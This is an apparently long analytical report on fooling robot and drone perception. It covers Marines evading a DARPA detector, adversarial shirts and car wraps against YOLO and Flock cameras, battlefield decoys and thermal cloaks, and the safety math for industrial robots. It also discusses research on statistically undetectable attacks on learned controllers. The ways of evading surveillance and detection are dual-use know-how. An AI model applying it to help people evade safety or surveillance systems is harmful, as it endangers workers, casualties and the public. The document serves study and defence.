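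Phil Root of DARPA told Scharre that none of the eight Marines was detected. Two somersaulted for 300 m, two hid under a cardboard box, and another stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him as he advanced.

The system had been trained only on people walking. A somersaulting Marine has neither the outline nor the stride of a walking person, and the box and the tree hid much of both. Scharre calls this distributional shift, a mismatch between a system's training data and the data it later has to interpret. The Marines needed no computed pattern or access to the software, but they had supplied the training data themselves, so they knew its limits in a way a stranger would not have.

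The anecdote shows that a detector with narrow training data can miss people who move or look unusual, but it is a poor guide to how often this happens. If each attempt had a 69 per cent chance of success, all eight would succeed about 5 per cent of the time, so the result is compatible with a true rate of around 70 per cent. This calculation also assumes that the attempts were independent, but at least four of the Marines worked in pairs. Task & Purpose mentions no comparison run in which someone walked up to the robot normally, which would have shown how often the system missed people without any tricks. Details also change in retellings, such as an article by WashU (2023), Washington University in St. Louis, in which the somersaulters cover 300 yards.

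Scharre told Task & Purpose that the test did not reflect what AI could do in 2023, and detectors have improved since then. But they still make errors on unusual outlines. In the 2025 LiDAR study described earlier, six detectors missed most of the people who carried everyday objects.

### The shirt and the car

In September 2026, Koebler stood in front of a camera belonging to the artist Simon Weckert, and a green box marked "PERSON" appeared around him on a screen. The box disappeared when he held Weckert's patterned shirt in front of him and came back when he took the shirt away. This was an easy test because the camera ran YOLO, the family of detectors that Weckert had used to design the pattern. A shirt held up also creases and moves less than one being worn.

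Weckert made the shirt in response to object-recognition cameras that police deployed near Kottbusser Tor, a subway station in Berlin. The police have not disclosed which software those cameras run, so Weckert does not claim that the shirt works on them. He plans to release a new pattern for every new version of YOLO.

Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity professional, runs a project called noRecognition, in which a machine-learning model generates patterns and tests them on detectors. The project had run 31.7 million tests, all digital, according to Fast Company Middle East (2026). TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) reports that Swearingen said the model had found patterns that defeated all 11 open-source detectors he tried, including software associated with Flock Safety's licence plate readers. He and Donut Media, which makes car videos,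 covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in one of the patterns and drove it past a commercial Flock camera. In August he said, "We proved it was effective."

Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) describes a more mixed result in the video of the test. The camera identified the bare Yaris as a vehicle with more than 90 per cent confidence. According to Swearingen, it does not save a photograph if its confidence is below 75 per cent. The camera still detected the car when the pattern was only on the bodywork, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view through them.

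The millions of digital tests were therefore a poor guide to what would happen on the road. It is also unclear whether the pattern caused the final miss. Almost every car a detector learns from has windows, so covering them with a plain wrap might have worked just as well. A run with a single-coloured wrap could have settled this, as the coat with randomly placed squares did in the aerogel study. The high threshold also helped, because a car scoring 74 per cent would be missed by this camera but not by a robot with a threshold of 50 per cent.

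### Mannequins and striped trucks

The mannequins in the first section appear in footage that Exilenova+, a Telegram channel, published in November 2026. Militarnyi describes improvised roadside positions where figures in military gear imitate mobile fire teams, the small air defence units that help protect Russian supply routes from drones. The channel's analysts inferred from the footage that this was "likely" an attempt to counter drones that find and attack targets on their own. Militarnyi cites no Russian statement of the purpose and no case of a drone attacking a mannequin or avoiding one.

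Other explanations fit the same footage. In May 2026, drone operators from Ukrainian military intelligence hit real fire teams on the roads between Donetsk and Crimea. A mannequin could divert such an attack from a real team even if a person chose the target. It could also make a road look better defended than it is. DonPress' *Z-канал показал, как армия рф пытается обмануть украинские дроны* (2026) describes the figures as scarecrows meant to imitate air defences on key supply routes.

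A drone hitting a mannequin is a success if soldiers placed it to absorb attacks, but a failure if they placed it to keep drones away. A count of destroyed mannequins would therefore mean little without knowing what the soldiers wanted.

Russian forces have also painted military vehicles in bold patterns that resemble the dazzle camouflage of First World War ships. According to Chapple, in *Zebra Trucks*, the patterns could hide vehicles from Ukrainian drones, but AI experts expect any vivid pattern to work only for a short time. Radio Svoboda's Ukrainian version of the report quotes the explanation that a drone will be less effective if its database contains nothing like the pattern. By the same reasoning, the advantage should shrink once developers add pictures of striped trucks to the training data, and bold stripes may then even make the trucks easier to recognise.

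### What a dummy weapon costs, and what it draws

Dummy weapons have a longer record than mannequins, and some evidence suggests that they attract fire. BBC's *Inflatable tanks and flat-pack guns* describes a video, shared by pro-war Russian channels in June 2023, of a drone apparently destroying a Ukrainian tank. Ukrainian footage then showed a laughing soldier pointing at the wreckage and shouting that they had hit his wooden tank. Forces News describes a similar Russian video of a drone homing in on an M270 rocket launcher, which the designer Victor Talanov identified as one of his inflatables. In both cases, the evidence is a strike video and the other side's word that the target was a dummy. A video of a hit also does not show whether a person or a computer selected the target.

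These decoys cost far less than the equipment they imitate. The Ukrainian company Metinvest makes a copy of the M777 howitzer, with a drainpipe for a barrel, for about £800, and soldiers can put it up in about 30 minutes. A real M777 costs about £3 million, according to NZ Herald. Some of the company's newer decoys have metal frames that soldiers can recover and repair, which lowers the cost per attack.

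Comparing a decoy's cost with that of the real weapon can mislead, however, because the enemy loses the ammunition it fires at the decoy. Édouard Maurin, who served at a command post during the fighting for Pokrovsk, argues in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (2026) that a decoy is profitable if the enemy spends more on engaging it than it cost, or if it gives the deceiver more freedom to act. He applies this to the unarmed drones that Russia launches alongside armed ones. They are made of foam or wood and carry a Luneburg lens, which strengthens their radar echo until it resembles that of an armed drone. They cost less than $10,000 each, while a Western surface-to-air interceptor costs from several hundred thousand to several million dollars.

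On the first measure, a decoy that costs *D* pays for itself if

*n* × *M* > *D*,

where *n* is the average number of interceptors that each decoy draws and *M* is the price of one interceptor. If *D* is $10,000 and *M* is $500,000, *n* only has to exceed 0.02, so one wasted interceptor pays for 50 decoys. Ukraine's Sting interceptor drone costs $2,500. Against that, each decoy would have to draw more than four interceptors. Cheap interceptors can thus make decoys a bad bargain on the first measure, though the decoys may still keep the defenders busy while armed drones get through.

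Maurin also wants to use decoys against the software that classifies targets, but calls this effect "my proposal, not an observed result". The direct evidence in the essay is a fake radio call in January 2025 that made Russian soldiers leave a bunker to check a trench. The call deceived people and was not a physical illusion. Maurin hypothesises that an unfamiliar decoy might fool a classifier until the system is trained on confirmed examples, and that even a decoy the software eventually rejects might use up processing capacity or an analyst's time. Maurin has a commercial interest in both effects as the founder of Fog Defence, a company that develops decoys.

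Decoy makers have to keep up with better surveillance. Russian drones and satellites can now distinguish traditional inflatables from real equipment, according to Euromaidan Press' *The Times: UK sends Ukraine "Ikea-style" flat-packed decoys* (2025). The British decoys are lifelike cut-outs of tanks and air defence systems. Metinvest has added heat and radar sources to its latest decoy Himars rocket launchers.

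Russia has also imported about €110 million worth of dummy aircraft, tanks and other weapons, mostly from China, according to an analysis by the trade-data platform Import Genius cited in Brüggmann (2026), *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg*. The customs code indicated plastic sheeting instead of steel. Brüggmann writes that such inflatable decoys can now imitate the heat and radio emissions of real vehicles and deceive radar. The import figures are good evidence that Russia expects decoys to be useful, but they don't measure how many drones have been deceived.

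Some decoys exploit how people search, and only have to be the first thing an observer finds. After Russian artillery fires, Ukrainian drone operators search for the gun. Russian troops leave a dummy launcher in plain view and hide the real weapon nearby, hoping the operators will stop looking once they find the dummy. Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* reports that Ukraine's 42nd Brigade discovered one of these dummies. In another case, Russian troops made a damaged tank look like the one that had fired, while the working tank sat in a separate, better camouflaged shelter.

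### Thermal cloaks against drones

Soldiers wear thermal cloaks mainly to hide from drone operators who use thermal cameras. Cooperativa's *Capas antidrones ayudan a hacer "invisibles" a los soldados ucranianos* (2026) describes a Ukrainian volunteer group that makes cloaks to hold in most of the body's heat. The article says the cloaks have saved lives but gives no figures. A Russian manufacturer says it has delivered more than 1,000 sets of one model, according to state-owned Vesti.ru (2026).

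The most detailed account of how cloaks perform comes from a Ukrainian battalion commander near the town of Dobropillia. In ForUA's *Антитепловізійні плащі й тумани* (2026), he describes Russian soldiers who cross open ground alone or in pairs without thermal cameras detecting them. The cloaks warm up as the soldiers move, and drones can then spot them. The soldiers have to hide until the cloaks cool, so an advance can take several days or even a week. The commander, who had little reason to exaggerate how well Russian equipment works, estimated that dozens of soldiers had got between the Ukrainian lines around the town. Autumn fog also helped them, so the cloaks may not fully explain their success.

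The cloaks warm up because insulation only delays the body's heat. A Russian manual quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Russian troops can’t hide from Ukraine’s killer night drones* tells soldiers to cool the cloak in the shade first and wear it loosely. It says the cloak soon begins to "glow" in a thermal image wherever it presses against the body.

A cloak can also be too cold. In footage from Ukraine's 63rd Mechanised Brigade near Lyman, Russian soldiers' cloaks stood out clearly as cold spots against warmer ground. Euromaidan Press (2025) cites Hamish de Bretton-Gordon, a former British Army colonel, who thought the contrast made the wearers easier to find. Trench Art blames cheap thermal blankets for a similar failure by troops advancing on the same brigade at night.

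The emissivity formula in the section on clothing shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a foil blanket with an emissivity of 0.1 is at 10 °C, the same temperature as the ground, and reflects a clear sky that radiates like a surface at −20 °C. To the camera, the blanket looks like a surface at about −17 °C, so the wearer appears as a patch 27 degrees colder than the ground. A good cloak has to match its background, which may change from grass to bare soil within a few steps.

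A cloak that hides a soldier from a drone's thermal camera may not hide him from its daylight camera. In winter, a drone killed a Russian soldier in a poncho that made him look like a penguin. He barely showed up in one attacking drone's thermal image, and the operators may have spotted him first with a daylight camera, according to Euromaidan Press' *A Russian soldier dressed as a penguin*. Small groups in anti-thermal ponchos also failed in an assault across open terrain and lost men to drone strikes, according to Ukraine's 60th Mechanized Brigade in Militarnyi's *Deceptive defense*.

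None of these reports describes testing a military cloak against a detector. The aerogel researchers found that fully insulated clothing had only a weak effect on detectors, so software might find a cold figure more easily than expected. But software trained only on warm bodies might miss a cold patch that a human operator would find suspicious.

### From documented use to a success rate

Footage, import data and soldiers' accounts show that people use these tricks in war. Calculating a success rate also requires knowing the number of attempts, and published footage is a biased sample of those attempts.

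Suppose 100 soldiers cross open ground in cloaks and 100 cross without them. Drones find 40 of the first group and 80 of the second, so the cloaks halve the risk of being found. The drone operators can publish videos only of the soldiers they found. The cloaks would look useless to viewers, who would see the 40 cloaked soldiers under attack but not the 60 who got through.

Footage of decoys has the opposite bias, toward successes. The owner of a plywood tank can share a video of a drone blowing it up, but has nothing to show when drones ignore it. Footage therefore tends to make cloaks look less effective than they are and decoys more effective.

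A success rate against autonomous perception also depends on whether a person or software chose the target. On some drones, a pilot picks the target and software only steers the final approach. If one of these drones hits a mannequin, the mannequin has fooled the pilot, and the software may not have classified it.

The most useful evidence would be the detector's logs, with the class and score it gave each mannequin, cloaked soldier and ordinary soldier the drone passed. The armed forces and companies that operate these drones are the most likely to have such records, but publishing them would help the enemy choose better decoys.

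## What goes wrong when a robot acts on a false observation near its human teammates?

A robot that misses a person may hit them, stop too late or report to its team that an area is empty. If it detects a person who isn't there, it may stop for no reason, send rescuers to the wrong place, swerve towards real people or use force where teammates are standing. The evidence is stronger for some of these harms than for others.

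| Harm | Main setting | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Collision or late stop | Industry | Calculation; a simulated car hit an altered cone, and a laboratory robot knocked over a vase |
| False report that an area is clear | Search and rescue | Inferred |
| Needless stop or slowdown | Industry | Normal behaviour of safety sensors; researchers measured its cost in simulation |
| Diverted rescue | Search and rescue | Inferred |
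| Swerve towards real people | Any | Inferred |
| Force against the wrong target | Military | Inferred from experiments in which people followed a robot's wrong advice |
| Dismissal of a motionless casualty | Rescue and military | Inferred from experiments on false alarms |

None of the studies behind this table documents a case in which a deliberate illusion led a robot to injure a teammate, but one could exist in accident files or military records that researchers have not seen.

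### A half-second delay beside a moving robot

Factories have an explicit rule for how far a robot must stay from people. The method, called speed and separation monitoring, is meant to stop the robot before a person can reach it. It comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) explains that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, absorbed this specification. The distance formulas are now in a binding annex to Part 2.

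Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards a robot that is moving towards them at 1.0 m/s. The gap between them closes at 2.6 m/s. If a patterned garment delays detection by half a second, the gap shrinks by

(1.6 + 1.0) × 0.5 = 1.3 m

before the robot even starts to react. The walking speed is the one engineers use when the system cannot measure how fast someone is moving. Within half a metre of the robot they assume 2.0 m/s, according to Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*.

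The full rule adds up everything that can bring the two together. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, give it as

*S* = *S*ₕ + *S*ᵣ + *S*ₛ + *C* + *Z*(person) + *Z*(robot).

*S*ₕ is the distance the person moves while the robot reacts and brakes. *S*ᵣ is the distance the robot travels before its brakes act, and *S*ₛ is its braking distance. *C* allows for how far a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it. The last two terms account for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

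*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) uses realistic values for an industrial arm: a reaction time of 0.15 s, braking at 2.5 m/s² and a minimum gap of 0.25 m. At 1.0 m/s, the robot needs 0.4 s to brake to a stop. If the 0.25 m covers the last three terms of the formula, the separation distance is as follows.

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Result |
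|---|---|---|
| Person walks while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.6 × (0.15 + 0.40) | 0.88 m |
| Robot moves before braking | 1.0 × 0.15 | 0.15 m |
| Robot brakes | 1.0² / (2 × 2.5) | 0.20 m |
| Reach and measurement errors | fixed | 0.25 m |
| Total | | 1.48 m |

With the half-second delay, a person who crosses the 1.48 m line is only 0.18 m away by the time the robot detects them. The robot hits them 0.07 s later at full speed, before the brakes have started to act. A delay of only a tenth of a second, or two scans for a LiDAR that scans 20 times a second, would use up the whole 0.25 m margin. The calculation assumes that the person keeps walking, but someone who sees the robot coming would probably stop.

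A slower robot needs less room, but a delay can matter just as much. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace*, a 2026 paper, uses the formula to calculate a separation distance of about 0.35 m for a small arm moving at 0.3 m/s and a person moving at 0.8 m/s. Half a second of delay would add 0.55 m, more than doubling it.

Software that recognises people can take this long without any deception. Bricher and Müller measured the delay of four deep-learning methods, from image capture until the robot had slowed down. On a graphics card from 2018, the delays increased the required separation distance by up to 1.4 m, or nearly 0.9 s at walking speed. Engineers can measure such a delay and allow for it, but not if it depends on what someone is wearing. In some poses, the methods failed to detect the person at all, which no fixed separation distance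 can compensate for.

### Sensors that do not have to recognise anyone

Many industrial robots rely on simpler sensors to protect people. A safety laser scanner sweeps infrared beams across a flat plane and sends a signal as soon as an object enters its protective field, according to *Safety laser scanner*, a glossary entry from the manufacturer SICK. A light curtain is a row of beams across an opening, and the robot stops when anything interrupts them. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes light curtains around the robot as the usual industrial solution. Pressure-sensitive floors respond to weight.

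These devices do not classify what they detect, so an adversarial pattern cannot cause a misclassification. A person wearing an aerogel coat or standing behind a guitar case still interrupts the beams. In the example above, a scanner with a large enough field would stop the robot in time, even if the camera never detected the person.

A mannequin or a cardboard box in a robot's safety field has the same effect as a person, so the field does not prevent needless stops. In the cells that *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes, the robot stops when the operator enters an inner field and slows down when the operator is in a wider warning field. Within the warning field, the robot's speed rises linearly with the operator's distance, from zero at the inner boundary to normal at the outer one. If the boundaries are 1.5 m and 3 m from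 the robot, an object left 2 m away holds it at a third of its normal speed until someone removes the object.

Safety sensors also have blind spots. DGUV, the umbrella organisation of Germany's statutory accident insurers, warns that reflectivity, distance and small objects such as fingers can cause wrong readings, and that users have to add the manufacturer's extra safety distances. MiR's *Field switching and Personnel detection*, a guide to mobile robots whose protective fields grow with speed, warns that the robot may drive over people's feet, which the fields do not cover. An arm or leg on the floor could also be below the scanning plane.

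Some robots also use force sensors to stop on contact, and these can be deceived too. *PhantomTac* (2026) describes small tags that inject false signals into a robot's touch sensors, an attack on the sensor rather than a physical illusion. In a test without people, a humanoid robot normally touched a vase after 2.5 s and registered a collision at 2.7 s. With a false force added, it registered a collision at 2.3 s and pulled back before it had touched anything. With a false force subtracted, it kept pushing until the vase fell over and broke.

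### The pressure to add recognition

A robot that stops for every object gets much less work done. Parma and colleagues simulated an arm doing a pick-and-place task near a person whose movements they had recorded. In 15,000 seconds, an arm that followed the standard rule and could only slow down or stop completed 41 laps. A version that could also move off its path to avoid the person completed 994, though it strayed a long way from the planned route. *Balancing safety and efficiency in large-scale HRC* points out that pauses are also hard to schedule around, because their length depends on how the person moves.

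Engineers can recover some of this time if the system can distinguish people from objects. In a feasibility study with one person and a single screw-tightening task, Bricher and Müller's best method shortened the task by more than 15 per cent compared with a laser scanner. Himmelsbach and colleagues propose a smaller separation distance for objects such as driverless carts, using a thermal camera to tell them from people by temperature.

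Relying on a thermal camera brings back the weakness that the simpler sensors avoid, because a person who looks cold to the camera could get the clearance meant for a cart. Nobody appears to have tested this with an insulated coat, so the risk is inferred, but such a coat changes the measurement the method depends on.

Recognition also affects where a robot steers. Suppose a mobile robot 0.8 m wide tries to keep 1.5 m from people and 0.3 m from other obstacles, and has to pass between a mannequin and a worker who are 3 m apart. If it recognises both as people, it passes 1.1 m from each. If the worker's clothing hides them from the detector and they appear on the map only as an unlabelled obstacle, the robot moves away from the mannequin and passes 0.7 m from the worker. Parma and colleagues warn of a related danger, that an arm that leaves its planned path to avoid someone may hit fixed equipment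 or confuse the operator.

Hartmann and colleagues note that Part 1 of the 2025 standard covers robots in industrial environments and excludes military and law-enforcement uses. It therefore does not apply to most of the other settings where these deceptions matter. The new edition requires a cyber threat assessment and protection against unauthorised access to control systems. Someone who deceives a robot with a patterned shirt gains no such access, so a factory could meet these requirements without considering physical illusions.

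### How one false observation spreads through a team

Rescue and military robots often work out of their teammates' sight. People act on what the robots report, so a robot's error can affect someone who never comes near the robot.

A simple model shows how repeated false detections can lead a robot's software to treat an empty spot as occupied. Suppose a detector reports a person in 90 per cent of looks at an occupied spot and in 10 per cent of looks at an empty one. Each detection multiplies the odds that someone is there by 9. If the software starts with a 10 per cent probability that the spot is occupied, one detection raises it to 50 per cent, a second to 90 per cent and a third to almost 99 per cent.

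Repeated looks should raise confidence in a detection only if each one provides new evidence. Three looks at a mannequin from the same place repeat one mistake, but the software assigns the detection as much confidence as it would after three independent observations. Sharing detections between robots can cause the same problem after a single look. If one robot sends its detection to a second, which passes it on as its own, the shared map counts one observation twice. To prevent this, each report has to identify its original source.

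The team's display may then show a "person" marker with no score, age or source. The rescue leader cannot tell whether three robots have each examined the figure up close or one robot glimpsed it from 40 m away. If a crew needs ten minutes to check a marker, checking six false ones takes an hour. Some of these trips may still be useful, because many of the objects mistaken for people in the forest-search study described earlier were belongings, and a backpack is a good clue to where its owner went.

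Asking other robots to confirm a detection helps with some errors more than others. In *DASH*, Wan, Yoon and colleagues (2025) simulated a surveillance team of ground robots, an AI agent and a human analyst. When one robot detects a possible target, its neighbours approach and photograph it from other angles, and the AI agent asks the analyst about images it is unsure of. Sharing information this way raised the mission success rate by 25 per cent, even under moderate attack.

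Wan and colleagues designed the system to find team members that an attacker had taken over, such as a robot that sends false data. But a mannequin can deceive a team whose members all work properly, because it looks like a person from all sides. If only one robot can see past a board or garment that disguises a person, its correct report contradicts the others and could bring it under suspicion. In the simulated system, disagreement leads the command centre to test robots with planted objects and, if necessary, reinstall their software. A healthy robot should pass the test, but its report of a person could go unused in the meantime.

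Later evidence can remove a marker for a person who isn't there, if it is the right kind of evidence. In the model above, each look that finds nothing divides the odds by 9, so if a passer-by has left, three clear looks lower the chance that someone is there from almost 99 to 10 per cent. If the figure is a mannequin, more looks through the same camera keep confirming it. The marker disappears only when a reading from a different sensor or a human visit shows that it is wrong, or when the software deletes it for being too old. A short expiry time removes mannequin markers sooner, but it also deletes the marker for a trapped person whom the robots can no longer see.

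When a robot misses a person, there is no marker to correct. Suppose there is an even chance that a casualty is in a room, and the robot would find them 90 per cent of the time. If it finds nobody, the chance that someone is there falls to 9 per cent, and the team can reasonably search elsewhere first. But if something lowers the robot's detection rate in that room to 20 per cent, the true chance is still 44 per cent, even though the map shows the same "clear" label.

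A false observation can occur without an attack. A foil rescue blanket has a low emissivity, so it can hide a casualty's warmth from a thermal camera, much as the foil blankets in the previous section changed how soldiers appeared to drones. Clothing worn to hide a soldier from enemy drones might also hide them from their own side's vehicles. Both examples are inferences from how the sensors work.

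In *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, a survey of 237 papers, Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri point out that camera-based autonomous systems act on what they perceive with little or no human oversight. Adding a person between perception and action should help, but only if that person questions what the robot reports.

### When people believe a wrong report

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct experiments on this question. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight images for 0.65 s each, four marked as containing enemies and four as containing civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember whether it contained enemies or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to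 fire a missile.

The robot's opinion was random. Participants did not know this, but the robot did tell them it could make mistakes. Each person completed 12 rounds without finding out whether their answers were right.

| Result | Experiment 1 (135 people) | Experiment 2 (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
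| Reversed the decision to fire or hold fire when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct at first | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the second experiment, people's final answers were less accurate than a coin toss. The robot's appearance mattered less than people's initial uncertainty. A life-size humanoid in the room had no more influence than a projection of it, and a plain machine that showed its opinion in a text box still changed people's answers in 65 per cent of cases. People who kept their answers when the robot disagreed had started with an average confidence of about 66 out of 100, compared with about 50 for those who gave in.

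The participants were university students and online volunteers rather than soldiers, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task did not resemble real military procedures. However, participants were more reluctant to abandon a "civilian" answer than an "enemy" one, which suggests that they took the stakes seriously. A robot deceived by a disguise might be even harder to doubt than one that answers at random. It would be right almost everywhere else, so its teammates would have good reason to trust it when the disguise fooled it.

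Trust can also depend on things that have little to do with accuracy. *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (2024) describes an experiment in which 20 members of the public and two emergency professionals searched a building with robots, as if inspecting it after a fire. In interviews reported in *Co-Movement and Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2024), 14 of 22 participants said closeness was the critical factor in choosing which robot to call for help. One participant, whose robot had temporarily stopped working, said they would only go back to "half trust".

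*Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) reports a similar mismatch between trust and performance in a computer model. Simulated people gave an unreliable robot a trust score of 73, although their team succeeded in only 33 per cent of its tasks. This result depends on the model's assumptions, so it is weaker evidence than Holbrook and colleagues' experiments with real people.

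People may also stop searching where the computer has marked nothing. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports this over-reliance in people looking for rare tumours in medical images. They missed far fewer tumours when the computer marked the right spot, and they reported more tumours that weren't there when it marked the wrong one. A rescuer searching drone images for a casualty has a similar task, though the study did not test searches for people.

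### After many false alarms

Designers of safety systems usually set alarm thresholds low to avoid missing anything, so most alarms are false. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* reviews evidence that people exposed to these false alarms often respond more slowly to later alarms, or not at all. Psychologists call this the "cry wolf" effect. An attacker could try to produce it by using cheap mannequins to trigger false alarms.

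Researchers distinguish compliance with an alarm, which means acting when it sounds, from reliance on it, which means assuming all is well when it is silent. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, asked whether false alarms are worse than misses. Experiments they published the following year suggested that false alarms are worse, because they reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses reduced only reliance. If this applies to robots, a few days of decoys could make a team ignore the robot's reports of people and distrust its "all clear".

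Newer experiments have less consistent results. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, people watched road scenes with warning sounds that were sometimes wrong. Once the sounds included false alarms, participants ignored them, whether or not the system was fairly reliable. Earlier driving studies reviewed in the paper had mixed results. Some found that false alarms made drivers comply less or respond more slowly in an emergency, while others found similar compliance at different false alarm rates.

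*The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021) found no cry-wolf effect in a task closer to robot search. Seventy people, mostly students, looked for mines in sonar images of the seabed with the help of software that marked suspicious objects. At one setting, the software raised a false alarm in 12 per cent of images without a mine and missed 11 of 50 mines. At the other, it raised a false alarm in 24 per cent and missed 5. Half the participants knew which setting was in use.

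Doubling the software's false alarm rate had no significant effect on trust or response time. Participants who did not know the rate became more willing to report a mine at the higher rate, perhaps because of the extra markings. At that rate, once participants had some practice, they were worse at distinguishing mines from other objects with the software than without it. Those who knew the false alarm rate trusted the software more.

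Nobody began to ignore the software, perhaps because half the images contained a mine. As a result, even at the higher setting, 45 of the 57 markings (79 per cent) were correct. If only one image in 100 contained a mine, as might happen in a real search, fewer than 4 per cent of the markings would be correct. Each mannequin an attacker adds lowers this share further.

### The motionless casualty

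A team that keeps finding mannequins will learn to doubt reports of motionless, cool figures in particular, because an ordinary mannequin doesn't move and isn't warm. But unconscious people also lie still, their clothing may be close to air temperature, and blood loss or hours in the cold can cool their skin.

Suppose robots report 100 figures in an area as people. Sixty are people moving about, 36 are mannequins and 4 are casualties who cannot move. Only one in ten of the 40 motionless figures is a person, although 64 per cent of all the reports are correct, which may seem good enough to justify checking every one. A team that ignores all the motionless figures is right about 36 of them but leaves the four casualties behind.

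The team would also get little feedback on its mistake, because it would see the rule confirmed whenever someone walked up to a mannequin but wouldn't find out about a casualty whom nobody visited. A soldier who stays still to avoid drones, or a worker who collapses in a factory that uses test dummies, could be overlooked in the same way.

No experiment described above tested whether people who have met many dummies overlook a real casualty. The inference that they might is based on the cry-wolf studies, which used alarms about road hazards and other events, and on the fact that a mannequin physically resembles someone who cannot move. It may be wrong, since Knocton and colleagues' participants did not become more dismissive when false alarms doubled.

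A mistaken dismissal can spread through a team in the same way as a false detection. If an operator labels a casualty as a dummy on the shared map, other robots may route around the person without reporting them again, and later crews have no reason to look. The casualty stays mislabeled until someone comes close enough to check, even though no attacker disguised them.

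## Can a robot tell an illusion from the real thing?

A robot can tell an illusion from the real thing only if the two produce different sensor data at some position the robot can reach. Patterned clothes and mannequins nearly always produce such a difference, but the checks that expose them are often slow, work only at short range or fail on some real people. An attacker who knows about a check can also prepare for it.

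### Scenes that no robot could separate

If a person and a perfect replica would give a robot the same camera images and LiDAR scans wherever it drives, the robot's software cannot respond differently to the two. A better detector or more computing time would not help, because the inputs would still be identical.

Shell and O'Kane (2019), in *Reality as a simulation of reality*, turn this idea into a definition. Let *x*ₖ be the state of the real scene at step *k*, and *h* the function that gives the robot's observation in each state. With primes for the staged scene, the staged scene is an illusion of the real one if

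*h*(*x*ₖ) = *h*′(*x*′ₖ)

at every step, however the robot chooses its actions. The last condition is the hardest to meet. A life-size photograph may match a person for a robot that stands still, but not for one that drives around it.

Shell and O'Kane also prove that an illusion survives if both sets of observations lose the same detail. Blurring two identical images leaves them identical, and it can make different images identical too. A decoy therefore benefits from distance, which removes detail from every scan and image.

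Staging a scene that responds to a robot takes a lot of work. Shell and O'Kane, who wanted to test robots rather than deceive them, used ten small robots to simulate, for one of them, a drive through an endless field of obstacles. That robot stood still while eight others acted as obstacles around it and the tenth waited outside its sensor range. The eight had to rearrange themselves after every imagined move. Even with the more efficient methods, the staged journey took about nine times as long as the imagined one, a delay that a robot with a clock could notice.

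In *From Virtual Reality to the Emerging Discipline of Perception Engineering*, LaValle, Center and colleagues (2023) describe illusions from the robot's point of view. The robot has a model of how the world works and tracks every state of the world that fits what it has sensed and done. If at least one state fits, the robot's picture of the world is plausible. An illusion is a picture that is plausible but false. If no state fits, the robot has found a contradiction, although the cause may be a faulty sensor or a poor model rather than an attack.

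### Attacks that leave no statistical trace

Even if each observation is plausible, a robot might notice that some occur too often or in an unusual order. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) studied how much harm an attacker can do without changing these statistics.

Their simplest example has two starting states, with probabilities of one third and two thirds. For a search robot, this could mean that a third of the rooms it visits contain a person. An attacker who reverses every observation makes the robot wrong every time, but the robot then reports people in two thirds of the rooms, which is suspicious. A more careful attacker makes every occupied room look empty and half of the empty rooms look occupied. The robot then reports a person in 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 of the rooms, as usual. It is right about only a third of the rooms, and no test of its observations can reveal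 the attack. Someone would have to go into the rooms and report back.

Franzmeyer and colleagues measure how detectable an attack is with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

*D* = sum over all *o* of *P*(*o*) ln[*P*(*o*)/*Q*(*o*)],

where *o* is a possible record of what the robot observes and does, *P* is its probability without an attack and *Q* its probability with one. They call an attack perfect if *D* is zero. The larger *D* is, the sooner the evidence adds up. For the attacker who reverses every observation, *D* is about 0.23 per room, so after about 13 rooms the evidence would typically favour an attack by 20 to 1.

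The researchers tested attacks with a small *D* on four simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. They gave the victim a detector of unusual behaviour, tuned to raise a false alarm 3 per cent of the time. The detector caught two older kinds of attack almost every time but rarely flagged the new one. Ten volunteers who watched videos of two of the tasks usually noticed the older attacks, but were about as likely to accept a video of the new attack as one with no attack.

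These attacks were digital and depended on abilities that a garment or a dummy lacks. The attacker knew the true state of the system and everything the victim had observed and done, and rewrote each observation before the victim received it. A mannequin cannot step aside when a robot approaches, and a printed coat has the same pattern whatever the robot does. The coat also cannot correct the LiDAR scan to match the camera image, or make people appear elsewhere to keep the usual number of detections.

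A robot can still miss an illusion that is detectable in principle. It may see the figure for only a second, or have no reliable record of what is normal in a new place. It also has to run the right check, because each check below tests for a different kind of flaw in the deception.

### Shadows in a LiDAR scan

An opaque object blocks laser pulses and leaves an empty region behind it in the point cloud. This LiDAR shadow is a physical invariant, a regularity that real objects must obey. For a sensor at height *H* and an object of height *h* at distance *d*, the length of the shadow on flat ground is

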